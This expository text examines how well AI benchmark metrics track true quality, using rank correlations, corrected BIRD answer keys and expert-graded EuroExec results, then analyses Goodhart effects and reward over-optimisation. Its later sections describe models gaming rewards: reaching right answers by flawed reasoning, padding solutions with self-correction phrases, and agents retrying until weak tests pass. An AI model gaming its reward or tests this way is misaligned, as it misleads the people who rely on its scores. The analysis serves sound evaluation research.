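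*Kendall's tau* puts the same count on a scale from −1 to 1:

tau = (C − D) ÷ pairs.

If no two models tie, every pair either agrees or is reversed, so D = pairs − C. Substituting this gives

tau = (2C − pairs) ÷ pairs = 2 × pairwise agreement − 1,

as Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Signal and Noise*. In *LexRubric*, for example, a model judge and three legal experts ranked six models. The judge agreed with an expert on 90% of pairs on average, which is a tau of 0.8. A tau of 0.4 sounds poor, but it means that 70% of pairs agree.

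*Spearman's rho* uses each model's place in the two orderings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then without ties

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (N × (N² − 1)).

Rho squares the differences in rank, so one large change lowers it more than several small ones. Suppose two rankings of six models differ only in that the second swaps the models in first and second place, third and fourth, and fifth and sixth. This reverses three pairs, giving a tau of 0.60 and a rho of 0.83. If instead the top model drops to fourth and the three below it each move up one place, three pairs are again reversed and tau is still 0.60, but rho falls to 0.66. A rho from one study is therefore not comparable with a tau from another.

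Neither statistic depends on where in the list a disagreement occurs, so swapping the best two models changes either one as much as swapping the worst two. A buyer who will use only one model may care more about *top-1 agreement*, which is whether both rankings put the same model first. For a single pair of leaderboards the result is yes or no, but over many pairs of rankings it becomes a rate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use it as a rate in *GenRubric*, where they rank eight answers to each of 700 questions, once by an expert's list of requirements and once by a model-generated list.

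Another useful measure is the score lost by trusting the metric, which is the check's highest score minus its score for the model that the metric ranks first. This is the only one of these measures that depends on how far apart the models' scores are, since the others treat a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 30 points.

### Six models from IneqMath

When two models have the same score, neither ordering nor reversal applies to that pair. *Tau-b* allows for this by removing ties from the denominator:

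tau-b = (C − D) ÷ √((pairs − ties in the metric) × (pairs − ties in the check)).

Sheng and colleagues' published scores for IneqMath provide an example. The check is overall accuracy, which requires both a correct answer and sound reasoning. All six models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are missing because the token limit apparently cut off many of their solutions.

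| Model | Answer accuracy | Rank | Overall accuracy | Sound solutions out of 200 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 1 | 6.0% | 12 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 2 | 15.5% | 31 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 3= | 9.5% | 19 | 2 |
| o1 | 62.5% | 3= | 8.0% | 16 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | 54.5% | 5 | 3.5% | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5% | 6 | 5.0% | 10 | 5 |

Grok 3 mini has the most correct answers but falls behind o4-mini, o3-mini and o1 on sound solutions, which reverses three pairs. DeepSeek-R1 overtakes Grok 3, which reverses a fourth. o3-mini and o1 tie on answers. The other ten pairs agree, so

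tau-b = (10 − 4) ÷ √(14 × 15) = 0.41.

Spearman's rho is 0.58, calculated as the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, with tied models sharing the average rank. The two rankings put different models first, and choosing Grok 3 mini instead of o4-mini lowers overall accuracy by 9.5 points.

These figures are less exact than they look. DeepSeek-R1 overtook Grok 3 by ten sound solutions to seven, which isn't a significant difference under McNemar's test, however the two sets of solved problems overlap. Even if DeepSeek-R1 solved all seven of Grok 3's problems and three more, the p-value would be 0.25. If the two models had stayed in their original order, tau-b would have been 0.55. o4-mini's lead over Grok 3 mini, 31 to 12, is significant whatever the overlap, but o1's lead of four problems is not. Grok 3 mini should therefore have lost first place, but it needn't have dropped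 as far as fourth.

Ties also invalidate the simple relation between tau and pairwise agreement. In *GenRubric*, lists of requirements written by Qwen3-Max put 42.7% of pairs of answers in the experts' order. Without ties, that would be a tau of −0.15. The reported tau-b was 0.26, probably because the lists often gave two answers the same score. Such ties lower pairwise agreement without reversing the experts' order. A study that reports either figure should also report how many pairs tied.

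### Correcting the questions in BIRD

Faulty answer keys can reorder a leaderboard even more thoroughly. Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in plain English into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. BIRD, a benchmark for these systems, had 100 methods on its leaderboard in October 2025. Its metric is *execution accuracy*. A program runs the system's query and a human annotator's reference query on the same database, and the system passes if the results match. A correct query can pass even if it is worded differently from the reference, but it fails if the reference is wrong.

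Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in an official subset of BIRD. An AI agent tested each question by running its own queries. It flagged 274 questions, and SQL experts confirmed errors in 228. The experts then added errors from an earlier audit and searched for repeats of the same mistakes.

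One question about a database of trading cards is what percentage of the cards without a power value are in French. The reference query gives 13% because it counts a card again for every language it appears in. Counting each card once gives 48%. Other references are wrong because annotators misunderstood the subject. For example, some took "K-12", which includes kindergarten, to mean grades 1 to 12.

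A database can also be too small to expose a wrong query. One question asks for the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, and the database stores lap times as text. A query that sorts the times as text is wrong because it places 11 minutes before 2 minutes. It still returned the right driver because no lap was that slow. Jin and colleagues added an invented lap of 11 minutes to expose the error.

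To see how such errors affect a leaderboard, they drew 100 questions at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that needed it. They repaired 41 reference queries, reworded 19 questions and changed the background information supplied with 17. They then ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected sets. Most of the agents used GPT-4o or Qwen2.5 models, which are now old. The table shows eight of the agents.

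| Agent | Original questions | Rank | Corrected questions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% | 1 | 71% | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% | 2 | 69% | 11= |
| GSR | 66% | 4 | 68% | 13= |
| Alpha-SQL | 65% | 5 | 78% | 3 |
| GenaSQL | 64% | 6 | 81% | 1= |
| CHESS | 62% | 7= | 81% | 1= |
| MAC-SQL | 58% | 14 | 75% | 5 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 15= | 52% | 16 |

The average score of the 16 agents rose from 62.4% to 70.5%, so the faulty questions had mostly caused false fails. Part of the rise may come from clearer wording, since the agents wrote new answers to the corrected questions. In 12 cases, CHESS went from fail to pass on a question where only the reference query had changed. In 11 of them, its original query already matched the corrected reference.

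The two rankings have a rho of 0.32. The published scores also give a pairwise agreement of 61% (67 of the 109 untied pairs) and a tau-b of 0.22. Someone who had chosen Contextual-SQL based on the original scores would have given up 10 points.

On its own, the 0.32 would prove little, because 14 of the 16 agents had original scores within 11 points of one another, and any sample of only 100 questions might have changed their order. Jin and colleagues therefore also compared the ranking on the 100 uncorrected questions with the ranking on the full development set, and found a rho of 0.85. Both comparisons used the same agents and the same sample, so if the sample had been too small to rank the agents, this rho would have been low too. The 0.85 is probably a slight underestimate, because several agents ran on a different model from the one behind their leaderboard entry.

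The control has limits. With only 16 agents, the usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.6 to 0.95 for the first correlation and −0.2 to 0.7 for the second, which overlap slightly. The control also tests only the uncorrected ranking. On the corrected questions, eight agents scored between 68% and 71%, so a few answers determine the order from seventh to fourteenth place. GSR dropped nine places although its score rose, and three more correct answers would have tied it with the seventh-place agent.

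The rise of CHESS is more secure, because it also came first when Jin and colleagues corrected the sample in three other ways: leaving the databases alone, replacing only the reference queries with an AI agent's versions, and replacing only the reference queries with people's versions. The full rankings were less stable, with correlations to the fully corrected ranking of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.59 respectively. When people repaired only the queries, they had to follow the questions as written, including the ambiguous ones. Even careful correction doesn't produce a single true order, so evaluators should say which faults they repaired.

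### Word overlap and expert opinion

Open-ended advice has no single correct answer, so the simplest metrics count the words an answer shares with an expert's. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), of the company Sovrano AI, compared such metrics with experts' marks in *EuroExec*, a benchmark of 413 questions that 47 specialists wrote about European business decisions. Two experts graded each answer on five qualities, marked it against a checklist for that question, and ranked the six models' answers.

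For 32 of the questions, the researchers also had an answer written by an expert. They used these answers to calculate BLEU, the old translation metric, and ROUGE, a similar measure from text summarisation. Across individual answers, BLEU's correlation with the experts' average grade was 0.27 and ROUGE's was 0.37. The averages for each model were as follows.

| Model | Experts' grade (1 to 5) | BLEU | ROUGE |
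|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.15 | 3.7 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.78 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.68 | 4.1 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.57 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.30 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Large | 3.10 | 2.4 | 0.36 |

Arnal and colleagues conclude that the weak relation for single answers doesn't carry over to the ranking of models. Opus 4.8 ranks first on BLEU. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 have the same rounded score on each metric, although the experts scored the best of the three almost half a point higher than the worst.

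Yet the rank correlations (tau-b), calculated from the rounded averages, are 0.70 for ROUGE and 0.60 for BLEU, both higher than the 0.41 for IneqMath. Much of this agreement comes from Mistral Large, which is last on every measure. Without it, tau-b falls to 0.52 for ROUGE and 0.36 for BLEU. Tau-b also penalizes ties less than reversals, and ROUGE reverses only one of the 15 pairs but leaves four tied. So word overlap could identify the weakest of these models, but it was little help in choosing among the others.

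DeepSeek V4-Pro, used as a judge, had the opposite problem. It graded the answers to all 413 questions and ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, a tau of 1. But its average grades were more spread out, from 2.72 to 4.54, compared with 3.04 to 4.14 for the experts. It also credited Mistral Large with 27.2% of the checklist items, while the experts credited it with 37.8%.

### Why a correlation can mislead

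Rank correlations are coarse when there are few models. Three models have only three pairs, so the reversal of Mistral and Kimi on τ-bench lowers tau from 1 to 0.33, with no possible value in between. Six models allow more values, but randomly shuffling the second IneqMath ordering would still produce a tau-b of 0.41 or more 18% of the time.

Almost any metric looks good when the models vary widely in ability. *LexRubric* ranked 18 models on legal questions, and three alternative judges each agreed with the main judge on about 99% of pairs. But four models scored below 18% and the other 14 scored above 56%, so in 56 of the 153 pairs, one model is at least 38 points better. A judge that could only tell the two groups apart, and guessed within each, would still agree on 68% of pairs and have a tau of 0.37. The actual judges did far better than that, but their 99% agreement is weaker evidence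 that they can separate two good models than it seems.

Researchers in machine translation met this problem years earlier. For a long time, they usually justified metrics such as BLEU (2002) by correlating a metric's average scores for a set of translation systems with people's scores for the same systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examined how much the correlation depends on which systems are in the set. A few unusually bad systems can produce a high correlation even if the metric barely distinguishes the rest. Mistral Large had this effect on a small scale in *EuroExec*.

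*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that in text summarisation, too, researchers mostly use metrics to compare systems with similar scores, but had validated them on all pairs, including the easy ones. In SummEval, a standard collection of summaries with human ratings, a fifth of the system pairs were less than half a point apart on one version of ROUGE. On those pairs, ROUGE's correlation with the human ratings was only about 0.08. The spread of scores also helps explain why stronger tests barely changed the order of SWE-bench models that ranged from 8% to 74%, but reshuffled the 30 leading agents.

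Noise usually lowers the correlation between two rankings. If either score is partly luck, the rankings will differ even when both scores measure the same ability, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a metric is bad. The size of this effect depends on how large the spread of scores between models is relative to the noise. Heineman and colleagues demonstrated this with small language models trained on 25 different datasets. They tested whether a benchmark would rank the small models in the same order as larger models trained on the same data. Neither the spread nor the noise predicted this well alone, but the ratio of the two had a correlation of 0.79 with pairwise agreement. They measured noise as the fluctuation in a model's score near the end of training, which is only one source of luck.

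Two rankings sometimes disagree most about the order of the best answers. In *GenRubric*, the lists written by the 8-billion-parameter version of the researchers' own model had a tau-b of 0.36 with the experts' lists across eight answers to each question. Tau-b fell to 0.20 among the three answers that the experts' lists ranked highest. Top-1 agreement rose from 38% to 55%, but mainly because it is easier to pick the best of three answers than the best of eight. Reports of top-1 agreement should therefore include the number of candidates.

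### Resampling the questions and the models

An evaluator can resample the questions to find out how much a rank correlation depends on them. The *bootstrap* draws a new test of the same length from the existing questions, allowing repeats, then recalculates both scores for every model and the correlation between the rankings. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results show how much the correlation varies. Each draw must use the same questions for every model, because a hard question tends to lower all their scores together. Resampling adds noise to already noisy scores, so a strong correlation is usually a little lower on average across the draws than in the original data.

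The same draws show which places on a leaderboard are secure. *LexRubric* used 20,000 draws, and for 143 of its 153 pairs of models, the 95% interval for the difference in score excluded zero. The exceptions included pairs among the top three models, which were statistically indistinguishable. Kimi K2.6 led Qwen3.6-Max-Preview by 0.09 points, with an interval from 1.06 points behind to 1.25 ahead. If another metric reversed those two, that should not count as an error.

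Arnal and colleagues used resampling to work out how many questions experts had to grade to tell neighbouring models apart. With 100 questions, the median p-value was below 0.01 for every pair of neighbouring models. Their comparison of expert grades with word overlap used only 32 questions, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

Resampling questions doesn't show how the result would change with other models. For a short list, the easiest way to test this is to leave out one model at a time. In the IneqMath example, tau-b rises from 0.41 to 0.74 without Grok 3 mini, and removing any one of o4-mini, Grok 3 or DeepSeek-R1 lowers it to 0.32. Grok 3 mini accounts for most of the disagreement, so "answer accuracy greatly overrates Grok 3 mini" is a more accurate summary than "answer accuracy ranks these models badly".

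### The highest correlation to expect

Evaluators should compare a correlation with the highest value that noise allows, called the *noise ceiling*. To estimate it, they split the questions at random into two halves, score every model on each half with the second-pass check, and correlate the two sets of scores. If that correlation is below 1, no metric can be expected to match the check's scores perfectly.

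Each half is half as long as the real test, so the correlation between the halves understates the check's reliability. If the halves correlate at r, the standard correction for the full length is 2r ÷ (1 + r), which turns a correlation of 0.70 into 0.82. If the metric's own reliability, found in the same way, is 0.95, the ceiling for the correlation between the metric and the check is √(0.82 × 0.95), or 0.88. An observed correlation of 0.85 is then about as good as possible, while 0.60 is disappointing. The correction applies to ordinary correlations between scores. For tau, an evaluator can report the uncorrected agreement between the halves and treat it as a low estimate of the ceiling.

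When the metric and the check score the same answers, their correlation can exceed the ceiling, because questions that happen to suit one model raise both of its scores. Taking the metric's score from one half of the questions and the check's score from the other half avoids this.

Disagreement between experts also limits how closely any automatic score can match their grades. In *EuroExec*, the correlation between two experts' grades for the same answer was 0.29. If their errors are independent, even a perfect measure of quality would have a correlation of √(2 × 0.29 ÷ 1.29), or 0.67, with the average of two such experts' grades. ROUGE's correlation of 0.37 for single answers is a little over half of that, which is weak, but not as weak as it first appears.

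The model judge agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with one another. When each expert ordered the six answers to a question, the average tau between two experts was 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the grading method, while the tau between the judge and individual experts was 0.47 to 0.51. The judge may be more consistent than any single expert, and so add less noise to each comparison. This is likelier than Arnal and colleagues' explanation that the result is an artefact of the judge's exaggerated scores, because tau uses only the order and exaggeration alone can't raise it. Greater consistency doesn't make the model a better judge, since it could make the same mistakes every time.

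Two experts often order the same six answers differently, but averaging over many questions removes much of this noise. In *EuroExec*, the ten harshest and the ten most lenient graders produced nearly the same ranking of models, apart from the top two.

### Reporting close pairs separately

A single correlation mixes easy comparisons with hard ones, so it helps to group pairs of models by the gap between their automatic scores and report how often careful checks favor the same model in each group. A buyer can then see how large a lead has to be before it is reliable. For example, the two might agree about half the time when the lead is under two points and almost always when it is over ten.

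On BIRD, by contrast, large leads were no more trustworthy than small ones. Among pairs of agents at least eight points apart on the original questions, the order stayed the same on the corrected questions in 19 of 32 pairs (59%), compared with 48 of 77 (62%) for smaller leads. The pairs are not independent, since 21 of the 32 involve Contextual-SQL or OpenSearch-SQL, the two original leaders. But both of those agents lost points when the answer keys improved, while most of the others gained. Adding more questions with the same kinds of error would have made their lead look more certain but no more accurate.

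## Why selecting and training on a metric widens the gap

An incomplete metric overstates a model's performance even if nobody has used it to choose or train a model. For example, a benchmark with incomplete tests will pass some faulty code from a model whose developers have never heard of the benchmark. Selecting or training on the metric can widen the gap between the score and the model's actual performance. When developers keep the highest-scoring version, or train a model to produce high-scoring answers more often, they favour anything that raises the score, including answers that the metric wrongly accepts.

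To separate the gap added during training from the original one, an evaluator has to audit the model's answers to the same tasks before and after training. Suppose the gap is 10 points before training and 25 points after. The incomplete metric produced the first 10 points, and the other 15 appeared during training. The model may not have learned to exploit the metric, though, because a higher pass rate can widen the gap by itself. The same caveat applies to METR's weak evidence of a widening gap between tests and maintainers. The evaluator should therefore also compare the share of passing answers that the audit rejects before and after training.

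### Four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, which they call Goodhart effects.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs with any inexact measure, because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. A company that tests 100 versions of a model and releases the top scorer will probably release a version that is good but that also happened to suit the questions.

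*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary answers, the longer ones may be better because they contain more information, but a model that learns to write ever longer answers will pass the point where length helps. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so the relation between readings and damage seen in ordinary weather fails in a storm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolating within known data and extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the behaviour changes sharply.

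*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises a score without improving what the score is meant to track. Well-researched answers tend to cite many sources, so the number of citations may predict accuracy. Telling a model to add citations raises that number without improving the research.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. For example, a vendor who wants first place on a leaderboard can train a model on the test questions. Manheim and Garrabrant recall a story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

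These effects often occur together, and one symptom can fit several of them. If a model's score rises while its results on a careful check stay flat, the cause could be luck, padding or leaked questions. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore ask for evidence of the mechanism before anyone names the effect. For example, testing on new questions of the same kind would remove gains from luck or leaked questions, but not from padding, because the model would pad its new answers too.

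### Choosing the highest score

To calculate the effect of luck in a simple model, suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The average score and average quality are both 0, so there is no gap on average.

Suppose we generate 10 answers and keep the one with the highest score. Quality and error are independent, so their variances add, and the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the winning score averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the winner's true quality averages about 1.1.

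| Answers to choose from | Average winning score | True quality of the winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The gap grew here even though nobody gamed the metric. Choosing by score was still worthwhile, because quality improved with every increase in the number of answers.

A more accurate metric shrinks the effect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general formula for normal errors. If quality and error both average zero,

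expected quality = score × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + error variance).

If the error is half as spread out as the quality, the fraction is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. The highest-scoring of 100 answers would then have a score of 2.8 and a true quality of 2.2, a gap of only 0.6.

Retesting on new questions removes the gap if the original questions happened to favor the winner, but it doesn't help if the metric always overrates the winner's style. The winner would answer the new questions in the same style, and only a second-pass check would expose the error.

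Pass-or-fail metrics behave similarly when an agent retries until its work passes. Suppose 5% of the agent's attempts at a hard task are good, and the tests pass all the good attempts and 10% of the bad ones. The agent submits the first attempt that passes, or a failed one if none does.

| Attempts allowed | Pass rate on the tests | Good submissions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 5.0% | 9.5 |
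| 10 | 79.1% | 27.3% | 51.8 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 34.5% | 65.5 |

Retrying makes the agent far more useful but also makes its test results far more misleading. The false-pass share is 65.5% in every row because retrying makes the tests no worse at judging a single attempt. An evaluator who reports the gap should therefore also give the number of attempts.

### Errors with heavy tails

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that stricter selection always improves quality. A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values much more often. In the Cauchy distribution, for instance, half of all values lie between −1 and 1, but about one in 100 is above 30.

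If the error in the simple model follows that distribution instead, the expected quality is about 0.7 for an answer with a score of 2, 0.2 for a score of 10, and 0.02 for a score of 100. True quality is still normally distributed and almost never exceeds 4, so a score of 100 has to be nearly all error. Mild selection therefore improves the answers, but extreme selection loses almost all of that improvement.

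*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this more generally. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score that an answer must reach eventually brings expected quality back to that of an average answer. If the error has a very thin tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error determines the outcome. It calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

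Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score answers. When one of them scored text written by a chat model, the scores were roughly normally distributed. A deliberate search for text with extreme scores found only modest ones. These results offer some reassurance about two small, older models, but less about current ones. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and quality are independent in practice.

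A pass-or-fail test can't produce an enormous score, so it can't fail in quite this way. But some type of bad answer may always pass, and if a model can produce such answers reliably, more training makes them more common.

### Effort taken from the unmeasured part

Selection doesn't change the answers, but training changes how the model writes them and can take effort away from whatever the metric omits. Suppose a model has 100 units of effort to divide between the part of the task that the metric measures (*m*) and the rest (*h*), so m + h = 100. Each extra unit on either part adds less value than the one before, so let the total value be √m + √h. The metric depends only on *m*.

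| Measured effort (m) | Unmeasured effort (h) | Metric (√m) | Value (√m + √h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Moving one unit from the unmeasured part (*h*) to the measured part (*m*) adds about 1/(2√m) to the value and subtracts about 1/(2√h). The gain exceeds the loss as long as *m* is smaller than *h*, so value peaks at an even split. Up to that point, the metric and the value rise together. A developer who compared them only in that range would conclude that the metric was safe to train on.

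*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the general case, in which people care about any number of things and the reward covers only some of them. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and community well-being, but they reward the system only for revenue and engagement. Limited resources mean that the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Putting everything into revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated the process, total value rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The same happened for every pair of goals the designers might have rewarded.

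In the proof, the system can trade a little of any unrewarded quantity that is above its minimum for slightly more of something rewarded. So if the process settles, every unrewarded quantity ends at its minimum. The resulting loss depends on how low that minimum is. In the square-root example, *h* can't go below zero, so value never falls below 10. If the unrewarded quantity can fall far enough, the loss has no limit under certain conditions.

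This assumes a fixed budget, which is realistic when answers have a length limit or an agent can take only so many steps. But training can also make a model more capable, which enlarges the budget. If the total grows from 100 to 200 and the model puts 160 into the measured part and 40 into the rest, value rises from the original 13.4 to 19.0, even though unmeasured effort has halved. The assumption also fails when the unmeasured part helps the measured one, as sound reasoning helps a model find the right answer.

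### Reward models and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, which stands in for human judgement because asking people about every output would cost too much. In the standard experiment on this subject, from 2022, Gao and colleagues used models of the GPT-3 generation to study what happens to true quality as a model optimises such a substitute.

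The researchers couldn't afford enough human verdicts either, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts on pairs of answers. They then optimised against a small model, by picking the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both models' scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell.

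For the best of *n* answers, the true reward followed the curve

R = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the reward model and *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. More exactly, *d* is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For this method the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so *d* is 1.2 for 10 answers, 1.9 for 100 and 3.2 for 60,000. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it began at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

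Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that the optimised answers became so unlike those the reward model was trained on that its scores stopped being informative. Luck alone can't explain the fall, because with normally distributed errors true quality would have kept rising. Larger reward models and more training data both helped. A penalty for moving too far from the original model had the same effect as stopping early, and gave no better true reward at any given distance from it.

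Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to find out how far the safe range grows with more data. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 verdicts from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of verdicts. By that rule, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 verdicts raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both curves are very flat.

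Their theory also implies that the KL divergence at which a developer should stop optimising grows with the logarithm of the number of verdicts. Stopping earlier forgoes some improvement, and continuing past that point risks following the reward model's errors. Both experiments, though, used a larger model in place of people, so neither measures what happens when that model is wrong about what people want.

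### Training on final answers alone

Mathematics models usually get their reward from an answer key instead of a reward model. A solution with the right final answer earns the full reward, however the model reached it. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express the problem in a formula. Let α now be the share of solutions with valid reasoning and ε the chance that a flawed solution still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds,

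accuracy = α + ε × (1 − α).

Training can raise accuracy by making valid reasoning more common or by making flawed reasoning reach the correct answer more often, and the reward is the same in both cases.

In one of their training examples, the model had to find the smallest number of weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among four coins weighing 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It began by weighing the 1-gram and 2-gram coins against the 3-gram and 5-gram coins. The two sides would differ in weight even if every coin were genuine, so the deductions that followed had no basis. The final answer, two weighings, was correct and earned the full reward.

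Their measurements are more encouraging than this example. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions with correct final answers before training, and in 8% after training on final answers alone. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 23.4% to 49.9%. If the flaw rates apply to those benchmarks, the gap between right answers and sound solutions shrank from about 6 percentage points to 4.

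By the formula, ε was about 7% both before and after training, so these figures give no evidence that the model became better at reaching right answers by bad arguments. Valid reasoning became more common, so a smaller share of the solutions with correct answers were flawed. Training on answers seems to have improved reasoning in this case, although Ye and colleagues maintain that it doesn't do so reliably. The comparison is rough because a model graded the solutions, and those from before and after training may come from different problems.

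*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results for two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training had also rewarded right answers. On 146 competition problems, 80.1% of the answers were correct, but mathematics graduate students judged only 39.7% of the solutions sound. About half the correct answers therefore came from faulty reasoning. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were correct, but none had a sound argument. The failures included guessing from examples and circular reasoning.

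Guo and colleagues attribute the gap they measured to the training, but they didn't test the same models beforehand, so they didn't show how much of the gap the training created. Their problems also include many olympiad questions, whose answers are often easy to guess. When guessing works that well, training on answers does much less to teach a model the proof.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well

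Including the reasoning in the reward, an obvious remedy, can make models worse. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. When Ye and colleagues added its average score to the reward for a right answer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for training on answers alone, and the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B dropped from 23.6% to 15.7%. The solutions grew longer and filled up with repetitive steps that raised the average step score.

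Their own method uses the process scores only to choose training examples, and the reward still depends on the final answer alone. For each problem, the model writes more solutions than training will use. A program keeps the correct solutions with the highest step scores and a similar number of incorrect ones. Accuracy rose to 51.7%, and Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct solutions instead of 8%.

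The filter is only moderately good. When it discarded half of the untrained model's correct solutions, it removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that discarding at random would have removed. About 18% of the solutions it kept were still flawed. The method also makes the pressure weaker and less direct but doesn't remove it, since solutions that the process reward model scores highly are more likely to become training examples.

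Checklists are another way to reward good reasoning. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first examined 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B. Half of the 388 solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step. Solutions with wrong answers also contained many correct steps, about half of the total, which a reward based on the answer alone would discourage.

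They then compared two ways of using a checklist written for each problem. The older method combines a model judge's verdicts on all the items into one score for the whole solution. In the new method, the judge assigns each verdict to a particular step. The program compares that step with the same step in other attempts at the problem, adjusts only the corresponding part of the text, and calculates the reward for the final answer separately. The table gives results on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 problems.

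| | Before training | One checklist score | Step-by-step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps judged correct | 60.8% | 80.8% | 85.2% |
| Right answers with a wrong step | 0 of 4 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 14 |
| Self-correction phrases per solution | 0.9 | 25.4 | 14.8 |
| Solutions with repetitive loops | 56.8% | 48.1% | 26.5% |

Both methods improved the reasoning and made the model announce corrections far more often. Xie and colleagues explain that the checklist score rewards visible effort, such as checking one's work. This looks like causal Goodhart, because careful solvers check their work but adding phrases about checking doesn't make a solution careful. With a single checklist score, solutions that looped were right 24% of the time, compared with 53% for the others.

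The results don't show that the checklist was the only cause. The comparison of phrases and steps didn't include a model trained only on final answers, and such training might also have increased self-correction. The accuracy comparison did include a strong answer-only method, which averaged 67.3% over six benchmarks. Training with the single score averaged 69.0%, and training with the step-by-step scores averaged 72.5%.

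### Visible tests and hidden attacks

Programming agents often run a set of visible tests while they work and revise their code until it passes. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this improves qualities that the visible tests don't cover. They had 15 models write four kinds of network program, three times each. In one condition, the agent had a description of what the program should do and one attempt, with no tests. In another, it also had a few visible tests, the means to run them and up to three rounds of repair. They then ran the programs on further functional tests and on attacks that the agent hadn't seen.

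Optimising for the public tests clearly improved results on hidden tests of the same kind. When MiniMax-2.5 had no public tests, its programs for looking up internet addresses failed all 24 hidden functional runs because of one mistake that stopped every lookup. With public tests, they passed every run.

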